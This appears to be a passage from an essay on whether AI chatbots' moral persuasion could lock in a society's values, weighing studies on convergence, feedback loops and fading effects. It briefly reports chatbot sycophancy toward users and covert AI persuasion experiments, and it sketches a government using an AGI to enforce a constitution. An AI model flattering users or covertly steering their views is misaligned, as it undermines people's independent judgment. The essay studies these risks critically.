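The skeptics are right that nobody should treat the effect of an assigned conversation as a forecast for the population. For a topic that people seldom raise, the average effect is probably close to zero. But the skeptics' evidence applies much less to people who regularly ask an AI what they ought to do. A version of Kalla's experiment could recruit such people, get their consent to possible hidden persuasion, and randomly assign them to a chatbot that leans one way on a moral question or to one that doesn't. The researchers would record every time the subject came up and measure views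 each month during the exposure and for a year after it ended. They could then estimate *e* for the people who were exposed and see whether the change levels off.

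## Judging whether such shifts could lock in values

If everyday AI use moved a population's moral views by a few points, that change would lock in values only if it also lasted a very long time and crowded out the alternatives. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill defines value lock-in as an event that causes one value system, or a set of them, to persist for an extremely long time. He compares present-day society to molten glass, which can still take many shapes but may eventually set.

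"AGI and Lock-in" (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives a more exact definition. MacAskill calls it the best he knows in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). Before a global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterward, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree, and values can keep changing within the smaller set. The definition covers only powerful actors, so Maria's opinion of factory farming matters only insofar as voters and customers influence those actors.

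No experiment could run long enough to observe lock-in. Researchers can only test whether the processes that might lead to it are at work.

### Enforcement and convergence

Values could become locked in because somebody enforces them or because nearly everyone comes to share them. MacAskill's main example of enforcement involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A dominant government could instruct an AGI to uphold a particular constitution, put it in charge of the army and police, and keep copies of the original AGI to check that later versions had not drifted. The constitution could then stay in force almost regardless of what citizens thought of it.

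The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that MacAskill confuses a takeover by one power with competition in which the fittest values become the most common. He also doubts that immortal AI would make values stable, because firms, nations and software can outlive any person and their values still change.

AI persuasion is directly relevant only to convergence. It could help a would-be ruler gain support, but a ruler with an obedient army doesn't need to persuade anyone. MacAskill also describes how, even without a dictator, each generation could pass on its moral norms intact if people could choose the preferences of the beings who come after them, including AI systems and perhaps their own children. He suggests that moral progress may depend on newcomers who form their views without too much guidance. If children grew up asking a chatbot what is right, that would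 be a much milder version of the same problem.

### From shared chatbots to shared values

The argument that AI could lock in values by changing opinions has four steps:

1. Many people consult a few AI models on moral questions.
2. Those models lean the same way.
3. Their users' views therefore converge.
4. The converged views shape later models, laws and schooling, which keep the views in place.

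*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) puts the number of LLM users at over a billion, but describes their most common use as writing, editing and generating ideas. Estimates of how often they ask for moral guidance are still guesses.

The best evidence that models favor the same values comes from Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible responses, each reflecting one of ten basic values, such as benevolence, tradition or power. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, then chose among the responses. For every pair of models, the correlation between how often they chose each value was at least 0.99. Among 47 Americans who did a shorter version of the task, the correlation between any two people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

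This contrast exaggerates how much more alike the models are. Most of the models answered 15,000 questions in five wordings, while each person answered about 107. With so few answers, a person's score for one value has a margin of error of around 6 percentage points, which makes people look more different than they are. The correlations also compare only how often each value was chosen overall, so two models could choose benevolence equally often but in different situations, and give different advice to the same user.

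The average person's choices correlated at 0.99 with the models'. If that result holds more widely, the models would pull people with unusual views toward typical American opinion rather than everyone toward something new. That kind of convergence might be more worrying, because moral reformers start out with unusual views.

Chatbots may also tend to agree with whoever is using them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot's first replies mostly agreed with the user in 26 of 30 decision tasks and mostly disagreed in only one. Such agreement could push people with opposite views further apart. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns of personal echo chambers, in which people hear only support for what they already think. MacAskill's definition of lock-in allows for a set of value systems, so a society's divisions could also become locked in.

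Evidence that users become more alike comes mainly from creative work. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies by de Rooij and Biskjaer found that AI makes people's ideas slightly more similar. Later work has weakened a more dramatic claim by Jiang and colleagues (2025), who described an "Artificial Hivemind" after 25 models wrote metaphors about time that seemed to form just two clusters, rivers and weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest used many different images. Jiang and colleagues had collected no human answers, so they couldn't show that models are more alike than people. Changing the instructions also made the models' answers more varied.

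None of these studies measured moral beliefs. Kalla's eight-week experiment, which did measure political attitudes, found a very small effect from covert persuasion.

The last step, in which converged views shape what comes next, is the least tested. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that AI could influence its own future training data even if developers filtered out all AI-written text, because the people who write the rest also talk to AI. The paper calls the long-run consequences "genuinely unknown". The idea that laws and schools would then preserve the converged views is an assumption.

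### A model of the feedback loop

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, tried to study the loop as a whole. They define lock-in as a set of ideas, values or beliefs becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person gathers evidence and also consults the AI, which bases its own estimate partly on the people's estimates. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own beliefs twice.

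Let *a* be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, compared with its own, and *b* the weight each person gives to the AI's. An old belief goes from one person to the AI, then to all *N* − 1 people, who report it back. Each round trip multiplies its weight by

(*N* − 1) × *a* × *b*

If this is below 1, recycled beliefs lose weight, new evidence outweighs them, and the group converges on the truth. If it is above 1, recycled beliefs gain weight exponentially, while new evidence builds up only at a steady rate and never catches up. A group of 100 people passes the threshold once *a* and *b* both exceed 0.1. With a million people, 0.001 would be enough, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

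They conclude that above the threshold, lock-in to a false belief is inevitable. But they prove only that the group will almost certainly not settle on exactly the right number. It could still get very close. In a large group with independent errors, the errors mostly cancel out before the belief becomes fixed. A mistake that nearly everyone shares, such as the acceptance of slavery for much of history, would be far more dangerous. The model leaves this case out because it assumes people's errors are random. It also assumes that people never talk to each other and that the question has a true answer, which philosophers dispute for moral questions.

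Qiu and colleagues then ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from Reddit. Another copy played a trusted authority that reported back a summary of everyone's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. For example, opinions were initially divided on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. They started with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended near 0.9. An authority that averaged opinions would have kept the group near 0.5, so the shift may reflect the leaning of GPT-4.1-Nano, which played every part.

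Qiu and colleagues' real-world data come from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over a year. They arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree, with general categories branching into specific ones. They then measured how closely two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages were related. The table shows the results for concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

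| Test | Diversity of concepts in users' messages |
| --- | --- |
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Fell (p < 0.05) |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 | Rose (p < 0.05) |
| Change in trend at three model updates | Turned downward each time (p < 0.05) |
| Heaviest users after updates | Fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |

The changes at the updates are the strongest evidence for the loop, because most other influences on what people write about change gradually. But Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity fell, and they call the evidence preliminary.

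The data also cover only what people wrote about, so they don't measure beliefs directly. If a man who used to ask about five religions now asks only about abortion, his messages become less diverse even if his beliefs haven't changed. No one checked whether the updated models had absorbed beliefs that earlier models had spread. To test that, researchers would need to follow users' moral beliefs across several updates and randomly assign some users to stay on the old model.

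### Assistants that hold people to their past

Values could also get stuck without converging. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns its user's values. Conditions in society keep changing, and so do the values that suit them. At each step, people move a fraction *w* of the way toward the values that suit current conditions. They also move a fraction *α* of the way toward the assistant's picture of them, which is always a little out of date. The assistant updates that picture by a fraction *λ* of the difference between it and the person's actual values. If conditions change at a constant speed, people end up behind by

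lag = (*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*) steps

With the model's default settings (*α* and *λ* both 0.1, *w* 0.05), the lag is 0.2 / 0.005 = 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's influence. Raising the assistant's influence, *α*, to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. If influence stays at its default and the assistant's learning rate, *λ*, rises to 0.5, the lag falls from 40 steps to 24. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore recommend "adaptive" alignment, in which assistants keep up with their users.

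The paper calls this result value lock-in, but in its equations people's values only lag behind conditions and eventually change at the same rate. In one simulation, the values of people with highly influential assistants seemed stuck after a sudden shock, but the run ended 120 steps later. With every other setting at its default, the equations imply that the gap between those values and the new conditions would halve about every 90 steps. All these settings are assumptions, so we can't use the model to estimate whether a real assistant would delay moral change by a week or a generation.

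The recommended solution also has a drawback. Although an assistant that instantly adopts its user's latest opinion won't hold her to an old one, it won't challenge the new one either.

### Does fading protect a society?

About a seventh of the effect of AI conversations on policy views remained after ten months. Because the effect fades this much, a single conversation is unlikely to lock in values. Most of the people it persuades will probably drift back to their earlier views, and the small effect that remains will compete with everything else they hear.

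But the conclusion fails if people keep using the chatbot. In the repeated-exposure model, new persuasion eventually replaces whatever fades, so the shift lasts as long as the exposure continues. The shift may also fade more slowly if friends and relatives have shifted too. Tomašev and colleagues model social influence as a pull toward the average of a person's neighbors, so if a chatbot has moved the neighbors just as far, that pull no longer draws the person back toward their earlier view.

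A temporary majority can also have lasting effects through institutions. Suppose 48% of voters want to ban narrow crates for sows, and a month of AI conversations before a referendum raises that to 52%, so the ban passes. A year later support is back at 48%, but farmers have rebuilt their barns and repeal would take another referendum. Any successful campaign can have this effect, and laws do get repealed, so one referendum is far from lock-in. The risk would be greater if the same few models influenced votes in many countries at once, or if the temporary majority changed a constitution.

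Children are a harder case. When the effect of an argument fades, people usually return to an earlier view, but a nine-year-old who asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat animals may not have one. Parents, teachers and friends will still influence her, but we can't assume that she will move toward the view she would have formed without AI. The experiments on AI persuasion described so far recruited adults, so they provide almost no evidence on this.

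Fading also makes it harder for AI to lock in values through persuasion alone. If a shift needs constant renewal, it lasts only while the models keep favoring the same values. Developers replace their models often, and ChatGPT's advice on moral dilemmas has already changed between versions. If people still follow whatever AI tells them, their views would change again when the models do. Lasting lock-in therefore requires something that stops the models from changing, such as a strong feedback loop or a government that controls them, which could combine enforcement with persuasion.

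### Persuasion as a means of moral progress

People who are open to persuasion can also be talked out of their mistakes. In a passage that Hanson quotes, MacAskill says the most important ways to improve moral views are reason, reflection, empathy, and persuasion based on them. His main example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* recounts that abolition began with religious dissenters in the 18th century. A chatbot could argue against a cruel practice to millions of people at once and answer each person's objections. Even if it persuaded only a few, those few might go on to change laws.

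Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, and Rehren and Blunden found little evidence that reasoning drives moral progress. AI persuasion also works for bad causes, such as the conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments, and a moral argument may contain few checkable claims. A chatbot that matched the average opinion of a slaveholding society would probably have defended slavery.

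Opinions can converge without anything having gone wrong. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), groups discussed issues such as facial recognition, some after their members had reflected on their views with an AI. During discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group shrank by 0.56 points after reflection with the AI, 0.45 after a non-interactive version, and 0.37 in the control groups. But the AI groups' overall change of opinion did not differ from the others', so there is no sign that the AI steered people toward one side. Judged by diversity alone, this convergence would be a loss, though people may simply have understood each other better.

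AI might also widen the range of views people hear. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) criticizes MacAskill for treating technology as the main cause of lock-in. Writing helped ideas survive for thousands of years, but it also led to many new ones. Schliesser thinks institutions, such as those that prevent empires, matter more than technology in keeping a society's values varied.

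### Who decides what values models express

AI companies currently make most of these decisions. Claude's Constitution describes how Anthropic's models should behave, and the model spec does the same for OpenAI's. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* argues that working out what character AI systems should have, and getting companies to build it, is among the most valuable things people can do today. But training data, the people who rate answers and the businesses that deploy chatbots also have some influence on how models behave. The similarity that Huang and colleagues found between American and Chinese models suggests that what developers have in common may matter as much as their separate rules.

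The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* argues that a model rewarded for leaving people's moral views unchanged might withhold information that would change them, even from users who want to reconsider. The institute proposes that an AI's influence should instead resemble that of a deliberative poll, in which ordinary citizens read balanced briefings, discuss an issue and then give their opinions again. Someone would still have to decide what counts as balanced. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill favors giving AI broadly prosocial motives and having it help users reflect on their own values, without promoting a particular moral view.

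### Keeping values open to revision

Other proposals aim to preserve variety. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) recommends chatbots that answer in several voices instead of one. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea, finding that more varied AI agents helped preserve diversity in the stories and hypotheses people wrote. But people may not choose variety if the alternative is easier. In the simulations of *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), people who let AI do most of the work outcompeted those who used it only for suggestions, despite reducing cultural variety more.

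MacAskill's most concrete proposal, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), is that major new laws and institutions should expire after, say, 20 years unless lawmakers renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A modern precedent is Intelsat, which created the first global satellite communications network. Its founders started with interim agreements, began to renegotiate them after five years and replaced them with a permanent arrangement four years later.

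An expiry date would help with the ban on sow crates, because voters would have to reconsider it after the effect of the conversations had faded. It would help less if chatbots still leaned the same way at renewal. Companies could also put expiry dates on the documents that set their models' values, and invite outsiders to help revise them.

More ambitiously, MacAskill imagines a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity debates what a good society would be before it does anything irreversible. He accepts the paradox that a society would have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to avoid locking in its values. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to limit competition between values for that long could itself cause lock-in, a danger he thinks MacAskill overlooks. Expiry dates are less open to this objection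 because a parliament or company can adopt them on its own.
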